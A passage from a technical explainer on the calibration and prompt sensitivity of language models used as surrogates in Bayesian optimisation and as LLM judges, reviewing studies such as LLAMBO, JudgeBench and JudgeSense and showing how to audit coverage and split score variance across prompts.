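The count alone is weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated surrogate would have two or fewer of five results within one $\sigma$ about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 5% to 85%, so the surrogate could be anything from severely overconfident to slightly underconfident.

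The squares of the five standardized errors add up to 20.5, whereas the average for a calibrated surrogate would be 5. If the surrogate were calibrated and its errors followed a bell curve, a total that large would occur in about one audit in a thousand. But the two largest errors account for three quarters of the total, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is sensitive to how rare large errors are assumed to be. Training runs sometimes fail outright, and a few such failures could produce the same pattern even if $\sigma$ is accurate for the other runs.

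The typical error here is twice the stated $\sigma$, which suggests doubling every $\sigma$, but five points are too few to estimate the multiplier precisely. Twenty points would give stronger evidence of whether the surrogate is overconfident. If eight of 20 results fell within one $\sigma$, the same 40% as here, a calibrated surrogate would have a less than 1% chance of doing that badly or worse.

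### LLAMBO and the Gaussian process

The fullest audit of this kind is still Liu and colleagues' test of their own method, LLAMBO, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. As described earlier, LLAMBO takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from repeated answers and shuffles the past runs before each answer. In the audit, it collected ten answers per configuration.

The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.7 and cut off the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. Both settings make the answers less varied than sampling from the model's own probabilities would. Using only ten answers also lowers coverage. Even if the model's answers followed exactly the right bell curve, an interval of one standard deviation around their mean would contain the real result about 63% of the time instead of 68%.

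The test used random forests, which combine many decision trees, with six hyperparameters and five datasets. Each surrogate was given 5, 10, 20 or 30 past results and then predicted the results of 20 new configurations. The test compared the language model with a Gaussian process and with SMAC, a conventional surrogate that also takes its uncertainty from the spread of many predictions.

LLAMBO predicted the results most accurately at every history length, with the largest lead when there were few past results. The Gaussian process had the best uncertainty estimates by both LPD and coverage. Its coverage was good even with five past results, while LLAMBO's came close only as the history grew. The Gaussian process achieved this with wider intervals, which suited its larger errors.

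Liu and colleagues also ran LLAMBO without the shuffling. Plain resampling gave narrow intervals with poor coverage, so it was overconfident, and its predictions were less accurate too. The effect of shuffling on $\sigma$ follows from a standard identity. If $r$ stands for the order of the past runs, the variance of the answers $\hat y$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\text{average over } r \text{ of } \mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid r)}_{\text{spread within one order}} + \underbrace{\text{variance over } r \text{ of the mean of } \hat y \text{ given } r}_{\text{spread between orders}}.$$

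Plain resampling captures only the first term, and shuffling adds the second. Averaging over orders also cancels some of the error from any single order, which is consistent with the gain in accuracy. However, the larger $\sigma$ isn't guaranteed to match the real errors, and Liu and colleagues say that the method isn't grounded in principled probabilistic reasoning.

In another variant, they removed the problem description and replaced the hyperparameter names with symbols. Both accuracy and calibration got worse. A builder who removes the names to save tokens may therefore need to check calibration again as well as accuracy.

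LLAMBO chose well despite its worse calibration. When expected improvement was used to pick one of the 20 unseen configurations, LLAMBO's picks were closer to the best than the other methods' picks at every history length above five. Its better $\mu$ apparently outweighed its worse $\sigma$. LLAMBO also had the lowest average regret in full searches over 50 tuning tasks, but the language model proposed the candidates in those searches too, so the result can't be attributed to the surrogate alone. The calibration result is based on five tasks and a model that is several generations old.

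### Why a circuit study found the opposite

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied nearly the same method to circuit design in *LLM-Enhanced Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Analog Layout Constraint Generation*. Their system, LLANA, helps to lay out an amplifier on a chip by choosing 14 weights that determine how closely the layout program places connected components. They simulated 500 layouts and asked GPT-3.5 to predict two properties: how well the amplifier rejects noise that reaches both inputs, and its offset voltage, a small built-in error. LLANA shuffles its examples as LLAMBO does. They reported that it beat a Gaussian process and SMAC on uncertainty, with better LPD for both properties.

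LLANA's result for noise rejection may not actually conflict with LLAMBO's. LLANA's noise-rejection predictions were also more accurate than those of the competing methods, and greater accuracy raises LPD. Chen and colleagues report neither coverage nor sharpness, so LLANA could have been as overconfident as surrogate A above and still have had the better LPD.

Accuracy can't explain why LLANA's LPD on the offset voltage was far better than the Gaussian process's throughout, because LLANA's errors only came close to the Gaussian process's once it had 30 examples. This suggests that the Gaussian process had poor uncertainty on that property. It had to learn the effect of 14 inputs from at most 30 examples, compared with six inputs in LLAMBO's test, and a kernel that doesn't suit the problem gives the wrong $\sigma$. If so, the Gaussian process was a weak baseline for this comparison.

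The study also has inconsistencies that make it hard to rely on. Its printed prompts still describe a machine-learning model and a dataset with classes, and don't mention a circuit. The figures for the competing methods are averages over three machine-learning models, which would make sense for hyperparameter tuning but has no clear meaning for an amplifier. The paper also reports the best uncertainty for its language-model surrogate, but then concludes that such surrogates are worse calibrated than probabilistic methods, in almost the same words as the LLAMBO paper. LLAMBO's finding is better supported because Liu and colleagues measured coverage directly.

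A stronger challenge to it comes from a model trained for this task. Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticOpt*, trained the open model Qwen 3.5 27B on more than 100,000 records of searches. Each step in a record included the mean and standard deviation from a conventional surrogate, so the model learned to state both for each candidate it proposed. The share of results within two stated standard deviations of the mean was closer to 95% for SemanticOpt than for a Gaussian process or two other conventional surrogates fitted to the same histories. However, SemanticOpt chose all the test points itself, and points drawn at random from the pool might have given a different result. If the result holds up, LLAMBO's poor calibration is a weakness of models not trained for this task and of estimating $\sigma$ from repeated answers, and training can reduce it.

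### Overconfidence in LLM judges

The calibration of LLM judges has been tested more than that of surrogates, though all the tests described below were run outside any search. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. They measured confidence in three ways: the number the judge stated, the share of the judge's ten answers that agreed with the majority, and the probability of the token that named the chosen answer. They used the last method on only eight models.

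| Judge | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated | ECE, ten answers | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 12 | 13 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64 | 18 | 35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 47 | 54 | 54 |

The ECE values are in percentage points, and the accuracy is for the run with stated confidence. GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than chance, with an average confidence of almost 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy and ECE with ten answers add up to 99%, so the ten answers were nearly always unanimous, even though the judge was wrong on about a third of the pairs. A search that estimated its uncertainty from such repeated answers would get a value close to zero.

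Mistral Nemo's accuracy was 20% and GPT-4.1-nano's was 27%, which is strange because guessing would give 50%. Accuracies this far below chance suggest that the judges' choices are negatively correlated with the correct answers, so a bias towards one position or a quirk in the scoring could be involved. Tian and colleagues don't explain it. The two models' ECE values for stated confidence, 74 and 57 points, are best left out of any estimate of how overconfident judges are.

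The researchers also propose a measure of their own, the TH-Score. It looks only at predictions with a confidence within a margin $\epsilon$ of 0% or 100%, usually 10 points:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\text{accuracy}-0.5} - 1\right) \times \text{share of predictions in that range}.$$

The TH-Score formula measures how useful the extreme predictions are for filtering data, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. A judge that reports 95% confidence on every pair and is right on 75% scores 28. A judge that reports 95% confidence on 30% of the pairs and is right on 95% of those scores only 17, even though it is perfectly calibrated on them. The published values also need care, because they are half of what the printed formula gives, and two of the paper's tables list the same scores for different models.

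As a remedy, Tian and colleagues have one model, called a fuser, read the verdicts, confidence and explanations of several judges before it decides. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 12 points to 6. A majority vote of the judges reached 80% accuracy and an ECE of 11 points, so part of the gain in accuracy came from having more judges. The rest came from the pairs where Qwen3-235B overruled the majority, correctly in 34 cases and incorrectly in 12.

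Results depend heavily on which model is the fuser. GPT-4o overruled the majority 118 times and was right only 6 times. Its accuracy was 50%, the same as when it judged alone, and its ECE was slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than as a single judge. A builder would need labelled cases to find a good fuser, and each score would take one call per judge plus one for the fuser.

### Measurements from 2026

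The problem persists in newer models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a specialised judging model with 14 LLMs, including GPT-6, and two other scorers. On prose with no reference answer, every LLM judge performed close to chance but was still confident. This is a problem for searches over text, such as prompts or written plans, where there is often no reference answer.

Afrin and Shihab found an average Brier score of 0.41 for eight small open judges that stated their confidence as a number. Always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. These judges have at most 7 billion parameters, so the result is better evidence about small scorers than about the best ones.

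In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, and scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning. But the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, newer models weren't always better than older ones, and several of the 15 did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. A builder therefore can't infer calibration from a model's release date or its place on an accuracy leaderboard. Answering questions is also a different task from predicting a measured result, so a builder would need to audit even the two best models separately as surrogates.

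### Where the overconfidence comes from

Tian and colleagues leave the causes to future work, and most of the proposed explanations have only indirect support. The best-tested explanation is that the spread of repeated answers doesn't measure the error they all share. LLAMBO's comparison with and without shuffling supports this directly, since only the order of the examples changed.

A related explanation is that models settle on one reading of the evidence too early. When Lei and Cooper gave GPT-4o two points and asked about the rest of the function in separate calls, the answers lined up along coherent curves, as though the model had already settled on a shape, although two points can't determine one. Early commitment can also inflate token probabilities, as it does after written reasoning. This may be why *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found token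 probabilities less well calibrated than stated probabilities.

Different models also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident and wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer. The reference label may be debatable in some of these cases. Neither a vote nor a fuser is likely to catch the errors in the rest, since the specialised model is confident and the median LLM verdict agrees with it.

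Training may also cause overconfidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) cites earlier studies in which overconfidence persisted after instruction tuning and alignment, the training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. This shows only that these stages don't eliminate overconfidence. Testing whether they cause it would require comparing the same model before and after them.

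Task difficulty also has a large effect. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and clearly underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that stated confidence barely changes when accuracy does, and the JudgeBench results fit this. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. For stated confidence, that sum is between 85% and 95% for 11 of the 14 models, although their accuracies range from 20% to 77%.

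Scoring candidates tends to get harder as a search progresses. Early on, the surrogate has to tell good configurations from terrible ones, but later it has to separate configurations that differ by a fraction of a point. If its confidence stays near 90%, it could be well calibrated in the first few rounds and badly overconfident by the last ones, so later audits should include at least as many real evaluations as the first.

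## Measuring how much the prompt changes the scores

The calibration audit kept the prompt fixed because a new prompt produces a different scorer. A separate test measures how different it is. This test compares the model's scores with each other instead of with real results, so it needs model calls but no training runs and takes less compute than the audit.

### Splitting the variation

The test scores the same candidates under several prompts that ask for the same thing, and repeats every call. For the tuning example, it could go like this:

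1. Take 20 untested configurations and fix the history of past runs.
2. Write five prompts that differ only in wording, format or the order of the past runs.
3. Score every configuration five times under every prompt, with the same model version and sampling temperature. This takes 500 calls.
4. Save the raw answers as well as the numbers that the program extracts from them.

Each score is then a sum of five terms:

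$$s_{cpr} = m + a_c + b_p + g_{cp} + e_{cpr},$$

where $c$ is the candidate, $p$ the prompt and $r$ the repeat. The overall average is $m$. The candidate effect $a_c$ is how far candidate $c$ lies above or below that average, and the prompt effect $b_p$ is how far prompt $p$ raises or lowers all scores together. The interaction $g_{cp}$ is the extra amount that prompt $p$ adds for candidate $c$ in particular. The rest, $e_{cpr}$, is sampling noise.

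Subtracting the scores of two candidates under the same prompt shows which terms can change a ranking:

$$s_{1p} - s_{2p} = (a_1 - a_2) + (g_{1p} - g_{2p}) + (e_{1p} - e_{2p}).$$

When a search uses a single prompt, the prompt effect shifts every candidate's score equally, so it cancels when two candidates are compared. Only the interaction between candidate and prompt, and the noise, can rank the two differently from their average scores across prompts.

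Suppose three candidates get these scores:

| Candidate | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| B | 68 | 82 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 |

The second prompt raises the average score by 11.3 points, which does not by itself change the ranking. But candidate A leads B by 2 points under the first prompt and trails by 2 under the second, so the choice of prompt determines which one the search tests. The interaction terms between prompt and candidate that produce this reversal are no larger than 1.3 points. An auditor who looked only at the average score would notice the increase but miss the reversal. The average increase still affects expected improvement and decisions based on fixed cut-offs.

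With one score per cell, the swap could also be noise, which is why the test needs repeats. The noise variance $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance among repeats of the same call, averaged over all cells. For the interaction, let $d_{cp}$ be the cell's mean, minus the candidate's mean, minus the prompt's mean, plus the overall mean. With $C$ candidates, $P$ prompts and $R$ repeats,

$$\sigma_g^2 = \frac{\sum_{c,p} d_{cp}^2}{(C-1)(P-1)} - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}.$$

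For A, B and C, the first term is 2.67. If each number in the table is the average of five calls and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the second term is 0.2 and the interaction has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The candidate variance $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the candidates' means minus $\sigma_g^2/P$ and $\sigma_e^2/(PR)$. The same formula gives the prompt variance $\sigma_b^2$ from the prompts' means, with $C$ in place of $P$.

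A useful summary is the correlation to expect between the scores from two different prompts, with one call per candidate:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for candidates, 8 for prompts, 1.6 for the interaction and 1 for noise. The prompt effect then makes up 84% of the total variance, but the correlation between scores from two prompts is still 0.72. If the errors follow a bell curve, one run of one prompt puts two candidates whose average scores differ by 2 points in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging ten repeats of the same prompt lowers this only to 19%, because the interaction is the same in every repeat. Reducing the interaction's effect requires several prompts, which a later section covers.

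The variance split can also overstate how much the prompt changes the ranking. If one prompt makes the model use a wider range of scores, the wider gaps between candidates count as interaction even when their order stays the same. A simple check is to count the pairs of candidates that swap places between prompts.

These measurements assume that the prompts are equivalent. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that an earlier version of their benchmark violated this assumption. One prompt asked whether a text was accurate and another asked whether it contained errors, so a judge that answered both correctly gave opposite answers and was counted as inconsistent. They noticed the mistake because the apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every judge, which suggested that the problem was in the test rather than the models.

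A hint about the problem also makes two prompts non-equivalent, because it adds evidence that a good surrogate should use. An audit should therefore treat hints separately from changes of wording.

### Separate calls or one answer

Studies of prompt sensitivity have mostly tested models on ordinary tasks such as answering questions, and less often as judges. Lei and Cooper's study is the most direct evidence for search because it tested language models as surrogates. The models saw a few points of an unknown function and predicted its value elsewhere, without writing out any reasoning. They made each prediction in a separate call (pointwise querying) or listed all their predictions in one answer (joint querying).

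The two differ because a language model reads its own earlier output. If $D$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the predictions, the probability of a whole set of predictions is

$$\text{pointwise: } \prod_j P(y_j \mid D), \qquad \text{joint: } \prod_j P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, D).$$

In a joint answer, a bad early prediction can therefore pull the later ones with it.

Lei and Cooper compared the methods on six models. The prompt gave two points and said whether the function was a bell curve or an S-shaped logistic curve. They collected 50 answers per condition at temperature 1. Joint answers formed smoother curves within each run, but more of their predictions could not lie on any curve of the stated type through the two given points. A joint answer could also have high token probabilities throughout and still differ a lot from the next run's answer. A search that took its $\sigma$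 from token probabilities would then estimate uncertainty differently from one that sampled repeatedly.

Pointwise predictions also had biases, reflecting assumptions that were not in the prompt. For the bell curves, the predictions rarely went above about 1, and the model often placed the two known points on opposite sides of the peak, although both could lie on the same side.

Joint querying saves calls but makes the order of the candidates in the list another source of variation. The builder should therefore shuffle the list as one of the prompt changes in the test. If a configuration's score depends on which configuration came before it, that will show up as interaction or noise.

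### Hints and warnings

Lei and Cooper tested the effect of hints by keeping the points fixed and changing the information about the function in the prompt. Some prompts gave no hint, while others included the word "nonlinear", the type of function with its formula, or, in the most detailed versions, a description of its shape or its exact parameters. One version named the wrong type. They measured the prediction error and checked which type of function best fitted the predicted curve.

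Naming the correct type of curve in the prompt lowered the error, and the predicted curves had the right shape more often. Adding more correct details helped further. Naming the wrong type made both measures worse, even though the data points were the same. Adding the word "nonlinear" barely changed the fit but could still change the model's confidence.

GPT-4o and the Qwen models tended to become more confident as the description grew more specific, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes gave more scattered predictions when the prompt contained a complicated formula. A more informative prompt can raise $\sigma$ with one model and lower it with another, so an acquisition function tuned for one may explore too much or too little with the other.

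In a tuning prompt, the sentence "deeper trees usually do better on this data" would be a hint of this kind. If it is wrong, it could skew the predictions for every untested depth, and resampling won't reveal the error because the sentence is in the prompt for every sample. Scoring the pool with and without the sentence shows how much it changes the scores, but only real results can show whether it is right.

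Asking the model what it assumes is a poor substitute for this test. In a separate experiment, Lei and Cooper asked the model to describe the pattern in one sentence instead of giving numbers. In some trials, it described the trend as unclear even though its numerical predictions rose roughly in a straight line. In another trial, it answered "linear decreasing" for points that visibly increased.

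The study also tested a warning that the data were underdetermined, so many functions of the stated type could fit them. This added little information, since there were visibly only two data points. With pointwise querying, the warning spread the answers out, mainly where the data constrained them least. A control warning about the colour, texture and smell of food left the answers close to those from the plain prompt, so the model was responding to the content of the first warning and not just to an extra sentence. With joint querying, both warnings had less effect.

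### Whether the uncertainty is in the right places

More spread is only useful if it appears where the data say least. Lei and Cooper measure this with uncertainty alignment, which works as follows:

1. Choose a type of function, such as a bell curve, and draw many random versions of it.
2. Keep the versions that pass through all the known points, within a small tolerance.
3. At each location $x$, compute the variance $v(x)$ of the remaining functions. This is the reference ambiguity.
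4. Compute the model's own uncertainty $u(x)$ at the same locations, from token probabilities or from the variance of repeated answers.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between $u$ and $v$ over all locations.

A result of 1 means the model is most uncertain where the functions differ most. For a bell curve with one known point on each side, this place is usually near the unseen peak.

With a neutral prompt, alignment was often weak and sometimes negative, meaning the models were more certain in ambiguous places than in well-determined ones. The warning improved alignment for both measures of uncertainty when the models were queried pointwise, but had much less effect when they were queried jointly. The paper gives these results only as a chart.

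Negative alignment is worse for exploration than a $\sigma$ that is too small everywhere, because changing $\kappa$ can't correct it. However, alignment uses only ranks, so a surrogate could have perfect alignment and still have intervals ten times too narrow.

The measure also needs a known type of function, which a real tuning job doesn't have. A builder could still run it on artificial functions to compare two prompts before the search, but the prompt that does better there may not be better for tuning.

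### The order of the evidence

The fall and recovery of confidence described in the previous section came from 300 runs in which the model received points one at a time, up to 20. The runs used six types of function, with ten examples of each. After every new point, the model predicted 41 values in separate calls, and the researchers averaged the token probabilities of its answers.

They used five orders. Three contained the same points, arranged with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or at random. Confidence bottomed out earlier when the informative points came first and later when the uninformative ones did. The other two included a false point, chosen where a Gaussian process was most certain and moved well away from its prediction. Accuracy dropped abruptly after the false point. The model recovered least when that point came near the end, since few good points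 were left to outweigh it.

Lei and Cooper compare the dip in confidence with the set of functions that fit the data, which can only shrink as points arrive. But the variance can grow even as the set shrinks, because a surprising point can rule out the likeliest explanation and leave several others that make different predictions. A temporary loss of confidence could therefore be a reasonable response to a surprise. The Gaussian process in the comparison couldn't show this effect because its kernel was fixed and its $\sigma$ didn't depend on the measured values.

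The dependence on order is harder to defend. With all 20 points in the prompt, the Gaussian process gives the same answer in any order, but the language model's answer could still change. A search normally lists its runs in the order it made them, so its early choices affect later predictions through both the data they produce and their position in the prompt. LLAMBO shuffles past runs to address the effect of position.

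### What the differences did to three searches

Lei and Cooper then ran searches with the language model as the surrogate, ten runs per condition. For the uncertainty in the acquisition function, they averaged $-\ln p$ over the tokens of the predicted number, where $p$ is each token's probability. This average has no units, so adding it to a predicted accuracy or energy is only a rule of thumb, as they acknowledge.

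The first search used GPT-4o on the Branin function, a standard test with two inputs. Each run started from five points and, in each of ten rounds, tested three new points chosen from 80 random candidates. The prompt described the function as unknown. On the ordinary Branin function, pointwise querying found better points than a Gaussian process did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers moved the best region and picked starting points whose values looked like those of the ordinary function, which suggests that the model was partly relying on a familiar shape. Pointwise querying beat joint querying, and the warning about underdetermined data helped on the altered function.

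The second search tuned XGBoost, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, to predict house prices. Qwen3.5-397B scored configurations of ten hyperparameters, and each run tested 23 of a fixed set of 128 configurations. In the third search, GPT-5.4 chose the thickness and porosity of a battery electrode from 200 simulated designs, of which only five were very good. Regret in the table is the gap between the best result found and the best available, averaged over the ten runs.

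| Surrogate or method | XGBoost, final regret | Battery, final regret | Battery runs that found the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC3, a conventional surrogate | 0.0043 | 0.0574 | 6 of 10 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0087 | 0.2718 | not reported |
| Language model, pointwise | 0.0107 | 0.1310 | 5 of 10 |
| Language model, joint | 0.0108 | not tested | not tested |
| Language model, pointwise with physics hint | not tested | 0.0500 | 8 of 10 |
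| Random choice | 0.0141 | 0.2696 | not reported |

On XGBoost, pointwise querying improved faster at the start, but joint querying caught up by the end. Both finished behind SMAC3 and the Gaussian process but ahead of TPE, another conventional method, which had a final regret of 0.0217. The choice of query method would therefore matter with a budget of eight runs but hardly at all with 23.

The battery result concerns added information more than wording. The study calls the extra text a warning, but that text included the information that low porosity helps at slow discharge and that porosity and transport pathways matter more at fast discharge. With only ten runs, the gap between 8 and 5 successes could easily be luck. If the runs are independent and there is no real difference between the prompts, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time.

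The study has other limits. Its tasks were mostly free of noise, whereas two training runs with the same hyperparameters can give different accuracies. The models wrote no reasoning before answering, and reasoning might reduce the differences between prompts or add new ones. Each search used a single model, so the larger benefit on the battery task could come from the task or from GPT-5.4. The searches also don't show whether a prompt helped by changing the model's predictions or its uncertainty, because both changed together. Splitting the variation in each separately would answer that.

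### Rewording the instructions to LLM judges

Studies of LLM judges cover far more models, although none of those below ran a search. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. Each item had two instructions with the same meaning, and each judge answered both instructions twice. The researchers took how often a judge's answers agreed across the two wordings and subtracted how often they agreed when the prompt was identical. The difference measures the effect of wording beyond the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

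| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, grouped afterwards into high and low | 2 | 7.4 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 2 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 2 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 points |

The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so the researchers also grouped the judges by company when they computed the statistical error. With this grouping, only the effects on coherence and correctness were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important in practice.

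The judges differed widely. On coherence, Llama 3 8B lost 33 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6. Size didn't explain the differences among the three Qwen models (8 to 32 billion parameters), the only family in which the study could compare sizes. The study included no OpenAI model.

For ranking, these figures can overstate the problem. If a new wording lowered every coherence rating by one point, agreement would fall to zero while the order of the summaries stayed the same. Most disagreements on coherence were by only one point. The comparison tasks are more relevant to search because a changed answer there means a different winner. They showed the smallest losses.

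The measure can also understate the effect in a noisy judge. Suppose the judge gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. Two answers from different wordings agree with probability $\sum p_k q_k$, and two from the same wording with probability $\sum p_k^2$ or $\sum q_k^2$. Subtracting the average of these last two gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

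If a judge always answers 4 under one wording and always 3 under the other, its average score changes by 1 and it loses 100 percentage points of agreement. If it instead answers 4 in 60% of calls under the first wording and 40% under the second, and 3 in the rest, its average score changes by 0.2, a fifth as much, but it loses only 4 points of agreement, a twenty-fifth as much.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement on coherence by 20.6 points through a direct connection and by 12.4 points inside an agent program. The smaller drop is misleading because the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts also fell, from 99.8% through the direct connection to 68.4% inside the agent program. The agent program sent items in batches of fifty, which may explain some of that fall, though the study didn't test the effect of batching separately.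 Whatever the cause, a builder should run the test in the same program and with the same batch size as the search.

### Small edits and the width of the scale

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made much smaller changes to the prompt in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They put typos in five words of the instructions, added three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven judge models then rated texts and images at temperature 0.

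Item response theory comes from exam design, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. The model used here gives every candidate $j$ a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and the probability of a rating of at least $k$ under prompt $p$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

The thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ show how strict the judge is under prompt $p$, and $\alpha_p$ shows how sharply its ratings separate good candidates from bad ones. The researchers computed two numbers from the fitted model. Prompt consistency compares how wide a range of quality each rating covers under the different prompts. Lower values are better, and the limit is 0.10. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and it should be at least 0.70.

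No judge passed both limits on every criterion. For summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, factual consistency and fluency but had a prompt consistency of 0.29 on coherence. GPT-4o-mini passed on coherence but failed on fluency, at 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a prompt consistency of 1.00 or higher on every image criterion, at least ten times the limit, although its reliability there was 0.92 to 0.94. A judge can therefore distinguish clearly and repeatably between candidates even though small prompt edits change how it uses the scale. Those distinctions may still be wrong, since the image judges' ratings barely correlated with human ratings.

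All prompts share the same $\theta_j$ in this model, so they must all put the candidates in the same underlying order. If typos made a judge score B above A, the model could only treat that as noise or as a lower $\alpha_p$. It has no term for an interaction between candidate and prompt, so its results can't show how often small edits swap two candidates.

The study also found that reliability generally rose when the judges rated dialogues from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 3. GPT-4o's reliability on naturalness, for example, rose from 0.57 to 0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. In JudgeSense, by contrast, grouping five ratings into two recovered about 59% of the lost agreement. Both results can be true because a finer scale makes small changes in the judge's assessment more likely to change the rating, but also keeps more information about which candidate is better. A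 search that switched to two classes to get stable answers would have many more ties.

Adding detail to the instructions improved prompt consistency in many but not all cases. GPT-4o's value for naturalness fell from 0.28 to 0.01 with detailed instructions plus written reasoning. Adding written reasoning to the same detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less consistent, roughly doubling its value on all five dialogue criteria.

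### Telling a prompt effect from noise

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two answers many times, and 13.9% of its verdicts differed from the majority verdict at temperature 1, compared with 7.9% at temperature 0. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%.

Yagubyan also compared two prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials per prompt for each of the two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Noise alone would probably have changed about one, because in the main experiment a majority of 20 trials matched the majority of 50 trials about 97% of the time, so two such majorities should disagree in at most about 6% of cases. The evidence for a prompt effect is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence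 interval for the share of verdicts that changed is about 9% to 49%. One of the prompts also asked the judge to work step by step, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

The same study split the variance of scores on a 10-point scale and attributed 55.3% to differences between questions and 44.7% to differences between repeats. A search also needs to know how much variance comes from the prompt and from the interaction between prompt and candidate, which the study could not measure because it used only one prompt. Repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is large compared with the average difference between the two answers to a question (0.36 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini). If the noise is approximately normal, scoring each answer once would put a pair 0.36 points apart in the wrong order about a third of the time. The study deliberately chose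 close pairs, which are similar to the candidates late in a search.

Changing the prompt's format can affect scores more than changing the temperature. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked judges to grade sequences of tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other software, and compared the grades with those of a fixed program. For one combination of judge and agent, a structured rubric for each criterion brought the grades 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to the program's than a free-form prompt did. Temperature made a difference of at most 0.25 points, and written reasoning at most 0.3.

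For a second combination, the rubric helped less, and on hard tasks it made the grades worse. A format that works best with one judge may therefore need retesting when the model changes. These results are also averages over many grades, so a small effect doesn't prove that the judge is stable. If a new format makes some grades too high and others too low, the ranking can change while the average stays the same.

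### When the parser is at fault

Some reported prompt sensitivity comes from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 versions of each prompt. The usual scoring methods compared the probabilities of the answer options or looked for an answer in a fixed format. With these methods, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge checked each response against the correct answer instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

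The ranking of the models also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of maths problems, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions, scores were stable with either method. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring.

The step that extracts a numeric score from the model's answer can make the model look more sensitive to the prompt than it is. A model might answer "0.91" under one prompt, "91%" under another and "roughly 90 to 92" under a third. A program that expects a percentage could record the first as less than 1% and reject the last, although the model's prediction had hardly changed.

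Parsing errors can't explain why a model predicts 70 under one prompt and 80 under another if the program read both numbers correctly. Bellibatlu and colleagues provide the best test of this, because their judges chose from short fixed lists of answers. Llama 3 8B's agreement fell by 33 points when the instruction changed, even though it gave a readable rating for every summary.

Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions. For 14% of the questions, some prompts led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one, even though overall accuracy barely changed. Across all six sets, three of which used a different model, the share was 27%. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, which is acceptable when measuring a model's average ability, but a search acts on the scores of individual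 candidates.

The LLM judge in that study also had an easier task than a surrogate, which has to predict a result that nobody has measured. The judge only had to recognise whether a response matched a known answer, and the researchers didn't vary its own instructions.

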